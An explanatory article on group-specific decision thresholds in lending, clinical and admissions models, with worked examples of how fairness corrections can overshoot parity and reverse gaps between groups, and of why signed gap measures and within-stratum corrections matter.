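# Reverse discrimination from group-specific decision thresholds: how it arises and how to prevent it

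## Decision thresholds, gaps between groups and the meanings of reverse discrimination

Banks, employers and hospitals often use a statistical model to decide who gets a loan, an interview or a follow-up call. The model gives each person a *score*, usually an estimate of how likely some outcome is, and everyone whose score reaches the *decision threshold* is selected. When members of one group reach the threshold less often than members of another, the organisation can narrow the difference by setting a separate threshold for one or each group. Group-specific thresholds are easy to implement and often work as intended. They can also go too far, or close one gap while opening another, so that the group formerly ahead ends up behind. People tend to call this reverse discrimination. The phrase ordinarily means discrimination against members of a majority or historically favoured group, but in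 discussions of automated decisions it covers at least three different things.

### From a score to a decision

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Its model gives an applicant a score of 0.72, which means an estimated 72% chance of repayment. The bank approves the loan if its threshold is 0.60 and refuses it if the threshold is 0.75. The right threshold depends on how much a bad loan costs the bank compared with turning away a good customer. The model doesn't determine this, and the bank can change the threshold without changing the model.

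Suppose 200 people apply, of whom 120 would repay and 80 would not. The bank approves 100 of them, 90 good borrowers and 10 bad ones. Four rates describe the result:

- The *selection rate* is the share of all applicants who get the loan: 100 of 200, or 50%.
- The *true positive rate* is the share of good borrowers who get it: 90 of 120, or 75%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of bad borrowers who get it: 10 of 80, or 12.5%.
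- *Precision* is the share of successful applicants who turn out to be good borrowers: 90 of 100, or 90%.

The bank can calculate its selection rate on the day it decides. For every other measure, it must wait to learn who repaid, and it may never learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Lowering the threshold can only raise the selection rate and the true and false positive rates, or leave them where they are. Precision usually falls, though it doesn't have to. There is also a fixed relation between the rates. Call the share of a group who have the outcome its *base rate* (here 60%). Then

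selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

which for this bank is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, build a proof on this identity, and it accounts for a good deal of the trouble with thresholds. Two groups can have identical true and false positive rates and still have different selection rates, simply because their base rates differ.

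Reaching the threshold can be bad for the person being scored. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* concerns models that flag convicted offenders as likely to reoffend, so a higher threshold is more lenient.

### Two groups and one threshold

An invented lender makes the arithmetic easier to follow. It has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and their scores fall like this:

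| Threshold | Group A at or above it | Group B at or above it | A's selection rate minus B's, if both groups face this threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 330 | 190 | +14 points |
| 0.60 | 400 | 250 | +15 points |
| 0.55 | 460 | 320 | +14 points |
| 0.50 | 520 | 400 | +12 points |
| 0.45 | 580 | 490 | +9 points |

The lender starts with a common threshold of 0.60 and approves 40% of A and 25% of B, a gap of 15 percentage points. Moving the common threshold changes the gap a little, but no threshold in the table brings it near zero, so the lender might consider separate thresholds.

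The table can't show whether the 15 points are unfair, because it contains scores but nothing about who would repay. The scores would look the same whether the model underrates B or the groups really differ in repayment.

### Three criteria of parity

Researchers have proposed many tests of whether a decision rule treats groups equally. Three are very common, and each requires a different rate to be equal across groups. D = 1 means that a person gets the decision, and Y = 1 means that the person has the outcome.

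- *Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates: P(D = 1) is the same in A and B.
- *Equal opportunity* requires equal true positive rates: P(D = 1 given Y = 1) is the same in A and B.
- *Equalized odds* requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates: P(D = 1 given Y = 1) is the same in A and B, and so is P(D = 1 given Y = 0).

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds as replacements for demographic parity, to which it raised two objections. First, a bank could choose its A borrowers carefully and its B borrowers carelessly and still satisfy demographic parity by approving the same percentage of each group. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect model whenever base rates differ. If 60% of A and 40% of B would repay, a lender that approved exactly those people would have a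 20-point gap in selection rates. Equalized odds always permits a perfect model, because such a model has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups.

That argument depends on the outcome data being trustworthy. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide from the open-source Python library Fairlearn, describes two situations in which demographic parity is the more sensible aim. The records may misrepresent the world, for example because past managers screened out qualified women, or they may accurately reflect an unjust world. The choice between the criteria is therefore partly a judgement about the outcome data, which adjusting the thresholds cannot settle.

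### Where group thresholds come from

Hardt and colleagues also gave a method for setting the thresholds, which leaves the trained model unchanged and adds a step after it. The organisation needs past records of each person's score, group and outcome to set the thresholds, but only the score and group to apply them.

A simple search over target true positive rates can identify the thresholds for equal opportunity. For each target, it finds the threshold in each group that produces that rate and calculates the total loss from the resulting errors. It then selects the target with the lowest loss. If the scores are continuous, every target is reachable, and each group gets one fixed threshold.

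Equalized odds is harder to satisfy, because a single threshold per group has to equalize both the false positive rate and the true positive rate. Lowering a group's threshold traces a curve of its true positive rate against its false positive rate (the *ROC curve*), and the groups can have the same two rates only where their curves cross. Often the curves don't cross at a useful point. Hardt and colleagues solve this by using two thresholds within a group. Their rule approves everyone above the upper threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves those in between at random with a set probability. The rule performs no better for any group than the model does for the group it predicts worst.

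Jang, Shi and Wang (2021), in *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification*, learn the thresholds from the distribution of a model's outputs in each group. In their example, a classifier labels photographs of faces as attractive or unattractive, and the method makes a *two-sided adjustment*, raising the threshold for one gender and lowering it for the other. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) tries a *one-sided adjustment*, keeping one group's threshold at 0.5 and moving only the other's.

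Much of the appeal is practical, because nobody has to retrain the model. *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy*, a study of skin lesion classification, recommends corrections of this type when the user cannot access or change the full model. A hospital that buys its software is often in that position. An organisation that changes its criterion can also recompute the thresholds in moments.

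There is good evidence that group thresholds, though simple, sacrifice little accuracy. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly drawn from US census surveys, and compared group thresholds with methods that alter the data or the training. They chose the most accurate model without considering fairness, then set group thresholds on its scores. At every level of disparity in error rates, this matched or beat the accuracy of all the other methods they tested, one of which took about ten times as long to fit as an ordinary model. The result covers tabular data and equalized odds, and Cruz and Hardt state explicitly that it does not address whether anyone should equalize error rates.

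Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, tried threshold adjustment and other corrections on models that predict which patients will leave opioid addiction treatment early. The corrections narrowed particular gaps, but often raised error rates for other subgroups or made predictions worse overall.

### Why the gap needs a sign

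The invented lender should write its starting gap as +15 points rather than 15. A *signed gap* is group A's rate minus group B's, with the order fixed before any correction, so a positive number always means A is ahead. If a correction left A at 25% and B at 40%, the signed gap would go from +15 to −15, but the largest rate minus the smallest would be 15 both before and after. If the correction overshot only to −4, the unsigned gap would fall from 15 to 4, which would look like progress even though B was now ahead.

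A lot of standard software computes the unsigned version. Fairlearn's demographic parity difference is the highest selection rate minus the lowest. Its ratio, lowest over highest, also loses the direction, and is 0.625 for the invented lender whichever group is ahead. In the guide's example of eighteen records in groups a, b and c, the difference is 0.25, and one has to go back to the records to find that a is ahead, at 75% against 50% for each of the others. Fairlearn treats true positive rates the same way, and PyTorch's *DemographicParityDifference* and the R package yardstick's *Demographic parity* do the same for selection rates. A decent reason to leave out the sign is that with five groups, for example, there is no obvious pair to subtract, but this reason doesn't apply when there are only two.

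Some measures are signed, but their makers subtract the groups in different orders. Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.equal_opportunity_diff* subtracts group B's true positive rate from group A's. AIF360, another open-source toolkit, subtracts the privileged group's selection rate from the unprivileged group's, so if A is the privileged group, the invented lender starts at −15. IBM's *Statistical parity difference evaluation metric* (2025) describes a measure with the same name as AIF360's but the opposite sign. A positive value means that the reference group is ahead, and IBM designates the privileged group as the reference, so the same lender starts at +15. (The same page gives the metric's range as 0.0 to 1.0, which seems inconsistent with its explanation of negative values.) An analyst who switched tools halfway through a project could report a reversal even though the rates hadn't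 changed.

Rivas and Frank's experiments show that reporting a gap without its sign can hide a reversal between groups. They trained models to predict whether people in a US dataset earn more than $50,000 a year, with and without a limit on the difference between men's and women's average scores. All the models were also trained to withstand small hostile changes to their inputs. On unaltered data, the limit changed the gap in true positive rates (men minus women) from +17.32 points to −2.97 for logistic regression, and from +8.74 to −8.70 for a small neural network. Without the signs, the network's gap would look almost unchanged, even though the limit reversed which group had the higher rate. These figures are averages over three runs, and the standard deviations with the limit were 4.37 points for logistic regression and 5.38 for the network. The network's reversal therefore looks fairly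 solid, but the one in logistic regression could easily be noise.

A test of whether a correction succeeded can also ignore the direction of a gap. In *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, Mackin, Major and colleagues adjusted thresholds in hospital models for asthma and readmission. They counted a correction as successful if the gaps in true positive rate ended below 5 points in absolute size, accuracy fell by less than 10%, and the rate of alerts changed by less than 20%. A gap that went from +12 to −4 points would meet the first condition. This may be reasonable, because the condition limits the size of any reversal and small reversals are often due to chance. But a reader who sees only the absolute gap won't know that the group that was behind is now ahead.

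### Three meanings of reverse discrimination

In terms of the signed gap, a *reversal* is a change in the gap's sign after a correction. *Post-processing Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook, contains a small example with six invented citizens and four invented noncitizens. A common threshold of 0.5 selects all six citizens and one noncitizen. The chapter then applies a rule that favours noncitizens whose scores are near the middle and disfavours citizens there, which for these ten people amounts to thresholds of 0.7 for citizens and 0.3 for noncitizens. This rule selects four of the six citizens and three of the four noncitizens, so the gap in selection rates, citizens minus noncitizens, goes from +75 percentage points to about −8.

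A reversal concerns group rates and doesn't require separate thresholds. Rivas and Frank used one threshold of 0.5 for everybody and kept the sex field out of the model's inputs, so the change came entirely from training. A reversal can also happen without anyone losing out. If a better model approved the same 40% of A applicants as before and raised B's selection rate to 43% at the common threshold, the gap would change sign even though no A applicant had lost an approval.

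Reverse discrimination can also mean *different standards for individuals*. With thresholds of 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B, the invented lender would approve 40% of each group. The gap is zero, so there is no reversal, and if the lender has the money for 150 more loans, nobody in A loses one. Yet of two applicants who both score 0.55, it approves the one from B and refuses the one from A. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* gives a starker example, in which a model flags white offenders at 50% confidence and Black offenders only at 80%. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* calls its own one-sided adjustment "positive discrimination". The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on discrimination at work, rejects the term "reverse discrimination". Its position is that "there is no such thing as 'reverse' discrimination", according to the text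 in FEDweek's *Issue Briefs*. Mondaq's *Reverse Discrimination and DEI* traces that wording to guidance of March 2025.

Group-specific thresholds don't always favour the group that was already disadvantaged. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) examines thresholds that equalize precision between groups. On data from COMPAS, a risk score used in US criminal justice, these thresholds are more permissive for white defendants than for Black defendants.

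It can be hard to tell whether group thresholds create a double standard or remove one. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases to show this. In the first, the best predictor of repayment combines a person's financial activity with a bonus or penalty for group membership, which looks like profiling, and enforcing equalized odds removes that adjustment. In the second, the best predictor uses wealth alone, and enforcing equalized odds adds a term for group membership, which they call "corrective discrimination". They chose the numbers so that group, outcome, original score and corrected score have exactly the same joint distribution in both cases. In either case, a bank would reach the corrected decisions by setting different thresholds for each group on the original score. An auditor who has only the scores, groups and outcomes therefore cannot tell the two cases apart without also knowing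 what went into the score.

The remaining meaning is a loss to one group that helps nobody, which is called levelling down when it is used to reach equality. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* gives a hypothetical case. Human graders catch 90% of serious cases of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. An algorithm would catch 97% in ethnic group M and 100% in everyone else, so all patients would gain, but a new gap of 3 points would appear. A clinic could close the gap by making the algorithm miss 3% of cases outside group M, but this would help nobody in M. Strict egalitarians regard the new gap as a wrong in itself, whereas those who give priority to the worst off can accept it, but only a very strict egalitarian would want to close it that way. The coin-tossing version of equalized odds can have a similar effect when it lowers the better-predicted group to the level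 of the other.

This kind of loss can occur without a reversal or separate thresholds. Suppose the invented lender stops using a data source that helped it recognise good borrowers in A but not in B. The common threshold stays at 0.60, A's selection rate falls from 40% to 33%, B's stays at 25%, and the gap shrinks from +15 to +8 percentage points.

Most losses to the group that is ahead are not of this sort. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested existing corrections and found that they substantially increased the benefits going to the unprivileged group. They also cut the privileged group's selection rate, with a large effect size, in 31.3% to 62.5% of tasks. These losses are closer to a transfer than to waste, and the privileged group may well still be ahead afterwards. Its members may still see the corrections as biased against them, which is likely, according to the paper, to make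 the corrections harder to adopt.

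## How moving one group's threshold can carry a gap past zero

The invented lender could narrow its 15-point gap without refusing anyone it already approves by leaving group A's threshold at 0.60 and lowering group B's. Lowering B's threshold always moves the gap in the same direction, so if the lender keeps lowering it after the gap has closed, the gap reverses.

### The gap as a function of one threshold

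Write R_A(t_A) for group A's rate when its threshold is t_A, and R_B(t_B) for group B's rate when its threshold is t_B. The signed gap is

D = R_A(t_A) − R_B(t_B)

With t_A fixed, R_A is constant. Unless the rate is precision, lowering t_B either raises R_B or leaves it unchanged, so D either falls or stays the same.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, prove a slightly stronger version. They measure a group's loss by how many of its members the lender refuses, counting either all of them or only those who would have repaid. If scores vary continuously and every possible score occurs in the group, this loss rises strictly with the group's own threshold and doesn't depend on the other group's. At most one value of t_B then makes D zero. Group A is ahead when t_B is above this crossing point, and B is ahead when it is below. Real scores take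 a limited set of values, so D falls in jumps as t_B rises and may skip zero.

The lender's crossing point is at 0.50:

| B's threshold | A's selection rate (threshold 0.60) | B's selection rate | Signed gap | Total loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40% | 25% | +15 points | 650 |
| 0.55 | 40% | 32% | +8 points | 720 |
| 0.50 | 40% | 40% | 0 | 800 |
| 0.45 | 40% | 49% | −9 points | 890 |

At a threshold of 0.45, the lender has a 9-point reversal, which it could repair by moving B's threshold, A's or both. Nobody in A has lost a loan, but if the lender had money for only 800 loans, it would have to take the last 90 from other applicants.

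Rivas and Frank prove an exact condition for a reversal in true positive rates, and the same algebra works for any rate. Suppose A starts ahead by e, and a correction changes the two rates by Δ_A and Δ_B. The gap reverses if and only if

Δ_B − Δ_A > e

When only B's threshold moves, Δ_A is zero, so the gap reverses if B's gain exceeds the starting gap. Lowering B's threshold from 0.60 to 0.45 gives B 24 points, which turns a 15-point gap in A's favor into a 9-point gap in B's favor.

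In the reversals that Rivas and Frank measured in their income models, both groups' true positive rates changed, but men's changed more. In logistic regression, the limit on average scores raised women's rate by 4.54 points and lowered men's by 15.75. In the neural network, it raised women's rate by 6.23 points and lowered men's by 11.20. If men's rates had not changed, men would still have been ahead by about 13 points in one model and 2.5 in the other.

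An organisation can also move only the threshold of the group with the higher rate. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) tests this on the COMPAS data, where a high score counts against a defendant. With a threshold of 0.45 for everyone, the false positive rate was 44.8% for Black defendants and 22.0% for all others. Raising the threshold to 0.50 for Black defendants alone cut their rate to 34.3%, which narrowed the gap from +22.8 points to +12.3. The gap in true positive rates narrowed from +22.7 points to +13.5. Neither gap reversed, and both fell to +1.8 points only when the threshold for everyone else also dropped, to 0.40. But the 0.05 increase for Black defendants lowered their false positive rate by more than ten points, and would have reversed a starting gap smaller than that.

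### Ways past the crossing point

The simplest way to overshoot is to move the threshold in steps that are too coarse. Suppose the lender had started with a common threshold of 0.55, which selects 46% of A and 32% of B, and then lowered B's threshold by 0.05 at a time. At 0.50, B's selection rate is 6 points below A's, and at 0.45 it is 3 points above, so no step produces parity. A lender that chooses the smallest gap without looking at its sign will choose 0.45, which reverses the gap, because 3 is less than 6.

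A finer grid of thresholds makes each step smaller. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes an auditing procedure for clinical risk models, searches 97 thresholds from 0.02 to 0.98, spaced 0.01 apart. With that grid, group B's selection rate would move by a little under 2 points per step between 0.50 and 0.45, if its scores were evenly spread there. But in a group with 20 people who have the outcome, any change in the true positive rate is at least 5 points, however fine the grid, and the change is larger where several of them share a score.

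Moving the threshold in equal steps also doesn't change the true positive rate by equal amounts. Jang and colleagues express a group's true positive rate as the area of its score distribution above the threshold, so the rate changes fastest where the scores are densest. In the lender's table, B gains 7 points from the first step, 8 from the next and 9 from the last. If the lender assumed that every step would close 7 points, as the first did, it would set B's threshold at about 0.493 and overshoot by about a point.

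A search that works perfectly can also produce a reversal if its target is too high. Suppose the lender's board decides that half of B's applicants should get loans, after seeing that figure in an industry report. The threshold in the table that comes closest is 0.45, which puts B 9 points ahead. A finer grid would let the lender reach 50% exactly, but the reversal would then grow to 10 points, which is the target minus A's rate.

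The gap can also pass zero when the scores and the threshold are both corrected for the same problem, even if neither correction would overshoot alone. Suppose the lender has reached parity by setting B's threshold at 0.50. Its software supplier then concludes that the model underrates B and releases a new version that adds 0.05 to every B applicant's score. With a common threshold of 0.60, the new model would select 32% of B, still 8 points behind A. But B's threshold is still 0.50, which now admits everyone who used to score at least 0.45. B's selection rate rises to 49% and the gap goes to −9 points, although the lender hasn't changed either threshold since reaching parity.

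Nagireddy, Ju and colleagues (2023) give evidence in *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning* that applying one correction after another can overshoot. They ran nine sequences of corrections on seven datasets and recorded the selection rate of the unprivileged group divided by that of the privileged group, so a ratio above 1 means the gap has reversed. In one set of cases the ratio began below 0.6, and a correction to the training data brought it close to 1. Adding another correction then often made the models "substantially unfair in the opposite direction". One correction that did this was the rule from the citizens and noncitizens example, which amounts to a pair of group-specific thresholds. Where the earlier correction had left the ratio below 0.8, adding this rule improved the ratio every time. Its effect seems to have depended largely on how much of the gap remained.

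Their results also show that a single correction can reverse a gap. When the original gap was moderate, a method that rebuilds the training data to obscure group membership sometimes pushed the ratio above 1 by itself.

Stacking corrections doesn't usually push the average gap past zero, though. Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022), in *Cascaded Debiasing*, tried 50 combinations of two or three corrections on four datasets. Without correction, the share of people predicted to have the favourable outcome was on average 12 percentage points higher in the privileged group. With two corrections, it was still 5 points higher. These averages can hide reversals in particular cases, and Ghai and colleagues ranked the methods by the absolute size of the gap, even though they note that its sign shows which group has the advantage.

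A target can also go out of date. *Software Fairness Dilemma* describes a very simple method called NaiveBase, which sets aside 20% of the training data and measures the privileged group's selection rate there. It then sets the unprivileged group's threshold at the score that would select the same percentage of that group, and leaves the privileged group's decisions unchanged. Compared with a more elaborate correction, NaiveBase had a smaller gap in selection rates in 19 of 32 tasks and a larger one in 4, but it was less accurate in 24.

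The paper states that NaiveBase ensures equal selection rates on the test data, but it matches the rates only on the records set aside. The rates will roughly match on later records if neither group's rate has changed, though chance differences between the old and new records can still leave a gap in either direction.

Suppose the lender uses this method while A's threshold is 0.55. A's selection rate is 46%, so B's threshold is between 0.45 and 0.50. A year later the lender becomes more cautious and raises A's threshold to 0.60, but forgets to adjust B's. A's rate falls to 40%, B's stays at 46%, and the gap is −6 points. The lender would get the same result without changing either threshold if enough of A's strongest applicants went to a competitor.

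The lender's own decisions can also change the rates. In the model that Valdrighi and colleagues use, a borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after a default, and a refused applicant's score never rises. They call it *overshoot* when a policy helps the disadvantaged group so much that this group later becomes the better-off one. The gap can then grow in the opposite direction. Their main result is that giving more weight to fairness can leave both the lender and the applicants better off, or at least no worse off. When fairness means equal losses, they have to assume no overshoot to get this result.

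Under these assumptions, neither group's selection rate can rise in the next round if the thresholds stay the same, because refused applicants stay below their group's threshold, borrowers who repay stay above it, and some who default drop below it. B can overtake A only if defaults lower A's selection rate more than B's, by more than the remaining gap. The lender would again be matching B to a rate that A no longer has.

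### A published one-sided method

In *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024) developed a one-sided method that avoids most of these problems on the data used to fit it. They were working on screening tools for primary care and noticed that a model tends to give lower scores to a group in which depression is less common. In the UK Biobank data, this group is men, so a threshold of 0.5 for both sexes misses a larger share of men with depression than of women with depression.

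Their answer is *population sensitivity-guided threshold adjustment*. Sensitivity is the medical name for the true positive rate. The steps, as Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2022) list them in a preprint of the same study, are:

1. Set every group's threshold to 0.5.
2. Calculate the true positive rate for the whole training set at that threshold, with all the groups pooled together.
3. For each unprivileged group, try every possible threshold from 0 to 1 and calculate the group's true positive rate at each.
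4. Keep the threshold whose rate is closest to the pooled rate.
5. Use these thresholds for new patients, and leave all the other groups at 0.5.

The method calculates the pooled rate only once, so the target doesn't move as the thresholds change. It also works for characteristics with more than two groups, such as ethnicity.

Dang and colleagues tested it on four datasets that differ greatly in size:

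| Dataset | People | With depression | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| LONGSCAN | 911 | 363 | US children with varying exposure to maltreatment, assessed for depression at 18 |
| FUUS | 4,184 | 528 | University students in Nice, France |
| NHANES | 36,259 | 3,168 | Random sample of the US population |
| UK Biobank | 461,033 | 18,112 | UK adults without depression at the start |

With logistic regression, women's true positive rate was 41 points higher than men's in LONGSCAN, 17 points higher in NHANES and 11 points higher in UK Biobank. The difference among the French students was not statistically significant.

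Dang and colleagues compared their method with four existing corrections in 32 scenarios, covering every combination of dataset, protected characteristic and type of model. They scored each method on a combination of balanced accuracy and how close the groups' true positive rates were. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of people with depression whom the model flags and the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. Their threshold method had the best score in 18 of the 32 scenarios. *Reweighing*, which gives some training records more influence than others, was best in 12, and two other methods were best in one each. Deleting the protected characteristic from the data was never best.

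This is a good result, but the combined score weights accuracy more heavily than closing the gap, and a different weighting could change the count. The threshold method also has an advantage on a score like this because it leaves the decisions for every privileged group unchanged.

Lowering the threshold for a group such as men flags more members who have depression, but also more who don't. Dang and colleagues accept these false positives because they consider a missed case worse than a mistaken flag in primary care, where a clinician will see the patient and can correct the error. They suggest that reweighing may be more suitable for specialist care. They want the false positive rate in the helped group to stay close to that of the whole population, but the search uses only true positive rates and doesn't enforce this.

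### Why the pooled rate is a cautious target

The pooled true positive rate is a weighted average of the groups' rates. With two groups,

P = w_A R_A + w_B R_B

where w_A and w_B are the groups' shares of all the people who have the outcome, and add up to 1. P must lie between the two rates. If the search can bring B's rate exactly to P, the gap that remains is

R_A − P = w_B (R_A − R_B)

Raising group B's detection rate to the pooled rate multiplies the starting gap by B's share of the cases, so it can't make the gap negative. Suppose women account for 60% of depression cases and men (group B) for 40%, and the model detects 80% of the women's cases and 60% of the men's. The pooled rate is 72%, and raising the men's rate to 72% reduces the gap from +20 to +8 points. If men accounted for only 10% of cases, the pooled rate would be 78%, and the remaining gap would be +2 points.

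The method therefore nearly closes the gap for a small group, but does much less for a large one. An organisation could recalculate the pooled rate and repeat the adjustment. Each repeat would multiply the gap by w_B, so the gap would approach zero without crossing it.

The exception occurs when a group has so few people with the condition that finding one more changes its rate by a large step. Suppose that 45 people in A have depression and the model finds 34 of them (75.6%), while 5 people in B have it and the model finds 3 (60%). The target is the pooled rate, 37 out of 50, or 74%. Lowering B's threshold far enough to find one more person raises its rate to 80%, which is 6 points from the target, compared with 14 points at 60%. The search therefore lowers the threshold, and the gap (A's rate minus B's) goes from +15.6 points to −4.4.

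This can happen only if B has fewer than half of the cases. B's original rate is w_A times the starting gap below the pooled rate, and the search never picks a rate further from that target. A's rate is w_B times the starting gap above the pooled rate, so B can pass A only if w_A is larger than w_B. Small groups also have the coarsest steps, and Dang and colleagues warn that finding the best threshold for them may be difficult.

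Applying three different targets to the lender's selection rates, with 1,000 applicants in each group, shows how much depends on the choice:

| What the lender aims for | Target for B | Nearest threshold in the table | B's selection rate | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pooled rate | 32.5% | 0.55 | 32% | +8 points |
| A's current rate | 40% | 0.50 | 40% | 0 |
| A fixed outside figure | 50% | 0.45 | 49% | −9 points |

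Aiming for the pooled rate leaves a margin before the gap reverses, but it also leaves about half the gap open. Aiming for A's rate closes the gap but leaves no margin, so a small overshoot reverses it. A fixed outside target is safe only while it is no higher than A's rate, and the search doesn't check this. For example, if a clinic was finding 80% of depressed women and met a target of finding 85% of depressed men, it would create a gap in men's favor.

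Some methods discourage overshooting parity because they keep comparing the groups. Jang and colleagues penalise the squared difference between the two true positive rates, which is zero at parity and grows when either group's rate is higher. Valdrighi and colleagues also consider a rule that minimises the loss of whichever group is worse off. Once B has caught up, lowering its threshold further no longer reduces that loss, because A has become the worse-off group.

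### A gap measure that is never positive

The pooled target protects against a reversal only on the training data. The groups' rates will be somewhat different on test data, so a reversal is possible there, but the summary measure used by Dang and colleagues could not show it. They define the gap as the lowest true positive rate of any group minus the highest. This is zero when all the groups are equal and negative otherwise, so, like an unsigned gap, it does not show which group has the higher rate. They treat a model as fair if the measure is between −0.1 and 0.1, although it can never be above zero.

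In the preprint, Dang and colleagues defined the gap as the unprivileged group's rate minus the privileged group's, so a reversal would have made the gap positive. They may have changed this definition because some of their characteristics have several groups. Keeping the sign would not have affected the comparison of methods, because the combined score uses the absolute size of the gap. The paper plots each group's true positive rate before and after correction, but only for the method that performed best on each characteristic. A reader could spot a reversal in those plots, but not in the summary figures for the other methods.

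## Choosing the wrong gap to close

An organisation can set thresholds that completely close a gap between two groups and still disadvantage the previously favoured group, if the gap it closed was not the unfair one. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders criticised the methods of the time for this, because they aimed to give men and women the same overall acceptance rate. They argued that if part of the difference in rates has a legitimate explanation, such methods "overshoot" and start to discriminate against men.

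### A difference that the choice of programme explains

The first example is an imaginary university with two programmes. It has 1,000 applicants of each sex, but most women apply to medicine and most men to computer science.

| Programme | Women applying | Men applying | Acceptance rate for either sex | Women accepted | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 800 | 200 | 20% | 160 | 40 |
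| Computer science | 200 | 800 | 40% | 80 | 320 |
| Both | 1,000 | 1,000 | | 240 (24%) | 360 (36%) |

Each programme treats men and women alike, but the university as a whole accepts 36% of men and 24% of women because more women apply to the programme that is harder to get into.

Suppose the university closes this 12-point gap by accepting 50% more women in each programme. Both sexes then have an overall acceptance rate of 36%, but medicine accepts 30% of women and 20% of men, and computer science accepts 60% of women and 40% of men. Because the overall gap is zero, even an analyst who tracked its sign would find nothing wrong, although men have a lower acceptance rate than women in both programmes.

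The University of California, Berkeley, had a gap of this kind in autumn 1973, when it admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study. A department-by-department analysis, which Žliobaitė and colleagues cite, found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women. Women tended to apply to departments that were harder for everyone to get into. Raising women's admission rates in every department until the overall rates matched would have enlarged that bias.

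### Splitting the gap in two

In the second example, the same people apply to the same programmes, but both programmes prefer men. Medicine accepts 15% of women and 25% of men, and computer science accepts 35% of women and 45% of men. Overall, the university accepts 19% of women and 41% of men. Some of this 22-point gap comes from where people apply and some from bias, and the task is to separate the two.

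Call each programme a *stratum*, meaning a set of people who share the same value of the explanatory factor. Žliobaitė and colleagues first estimate the rate r that each stratum would have had without bias, taking the midpoint of the men's rate and the women's rate. That gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. The explained difference is the gap that would remain if everyone faced those rates:

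explained difference = sum over strata of (share of men who are in the stratum − share of women who are in it) × r

For the university, this is (0.2 − 0.8) × 20% + (0.8 − 0.2) × 40%, or 12 points. The other 10 points are unexplained.

The unexplained part simplifies to a weighted average of the gaps within the strata, where each stratum's weight is the average of the two shares in the formula. Both programmes have a gap of 10 points, so the average is 10. In the "corrected" first example, the gaps (men minus women) are −10 points in medicine and −20 in computer science, and the two programmes have equal weight. The correction therefore moved the unexplained gap from 0 to −15 points while moving the total from +12 to 0.

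The total acceptance rate can even be higher for the group that is discriminated against. Suppose the programmes keep the biased acceptance rates of the second example, but 800 of the women apply to computer science and 800 of the men to medicine. The university then accepts 31% of women and 29% of men, although each programme's acceptance rate is 10 percentage points lower for women than for men. If the university tried to close the total gap, it would take places away from women. Žliobaitė and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated admissions when few women applied to the more competitive programme.

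### Correcting within each stratum

The safeguard is to close the gap within each stratum and leave the explained difference in place. In the second example, the university would accept 20% of each sex in medicine and 40% of each sex in computer science. Women's overall rate would rise from 19% to 24%, and men's would fall from 41% to 36%. The remaining 12-point gap would come entirely from which program people applied to.

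With thresholds, this can mean setting a separate one for each group in each stratum. Žliobaitė and colleagues tried this with a decision tree, which gives many people the same score, and it did worse than their two main methods, which change the training data instead. Local massaging finds the borderline cases in each stratum, then relabels some rejected women as accepted and some accepted men as rejected. The other method duplicates and deletes borderline records for the same purpose.

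They compared these methods with the older versions, which ignore strata, on 15,696 records from the US census dataset Adult and 60,420 from the 2001 Dutch census, using income as the outcome. On the US data, the older version of massaging removed the whole gap between men and women. When marital status was treated as a legitimate explanation, that correction left a clear reverse gap among people of the same marital status. Smaller reversals appeared when working hours or age was the explanation, and on the Dutch data when education was. The new methods brought the unexplained gap close to zero for nearly every factor on the US data, but did less well on the Dutch data. Accuracy fell by 5% at most.

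The largest reversals therefore depend on explanations that are hard to defend. Working hours justify a difference in income much better than marital status does, and the reversal was smaller when working hours were the explanation.

The choice of r also matters. The midpoint rates would admit 600 people, as before, but medicine would take 200 of them instead of 170 and computer science 400 instead of 430. A university with a fixed number of places in each programme can't do that. It could still treat the sexes alike by using each programme's actual overall rate, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science. The explained difference would then be 15.6 points and the unexplained part only 6.4. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject these rates because the bias against women has lowered the rate of the programme that most women choose, so some of the discrimination would be counted as explained.

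Several factors, such as hours and experience, can matter at once. If every combination gets its own stratum, some people soon have nobody to be compared with, and a stratum of one person can't show discrimination. An organisation could therefore hide a gap by adding factors. Instead of using every combination, Žliobaitė and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to form 5 to 16 groups of broadly similar people, leaving out attributes that closely track sex. The older methods overcorrected here too, but the new ones didn't.

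### When the explanation is itself unfair

All of this assumes that the explanatory factor is a fair basis for different treatment, as Žliobaitė and colleagues acknowledge. They require the law or an expert in the field to name the factor, and they assume that past decisions contain no hidden discrimination through it. Their example of a factor that probably fails is the "relationship" field in the US data, which has values such as "husband" and "wife" and explains much of the difference between men's and women's incomes. Accepting it would excuse most of the gap based on a field that largely records sex.

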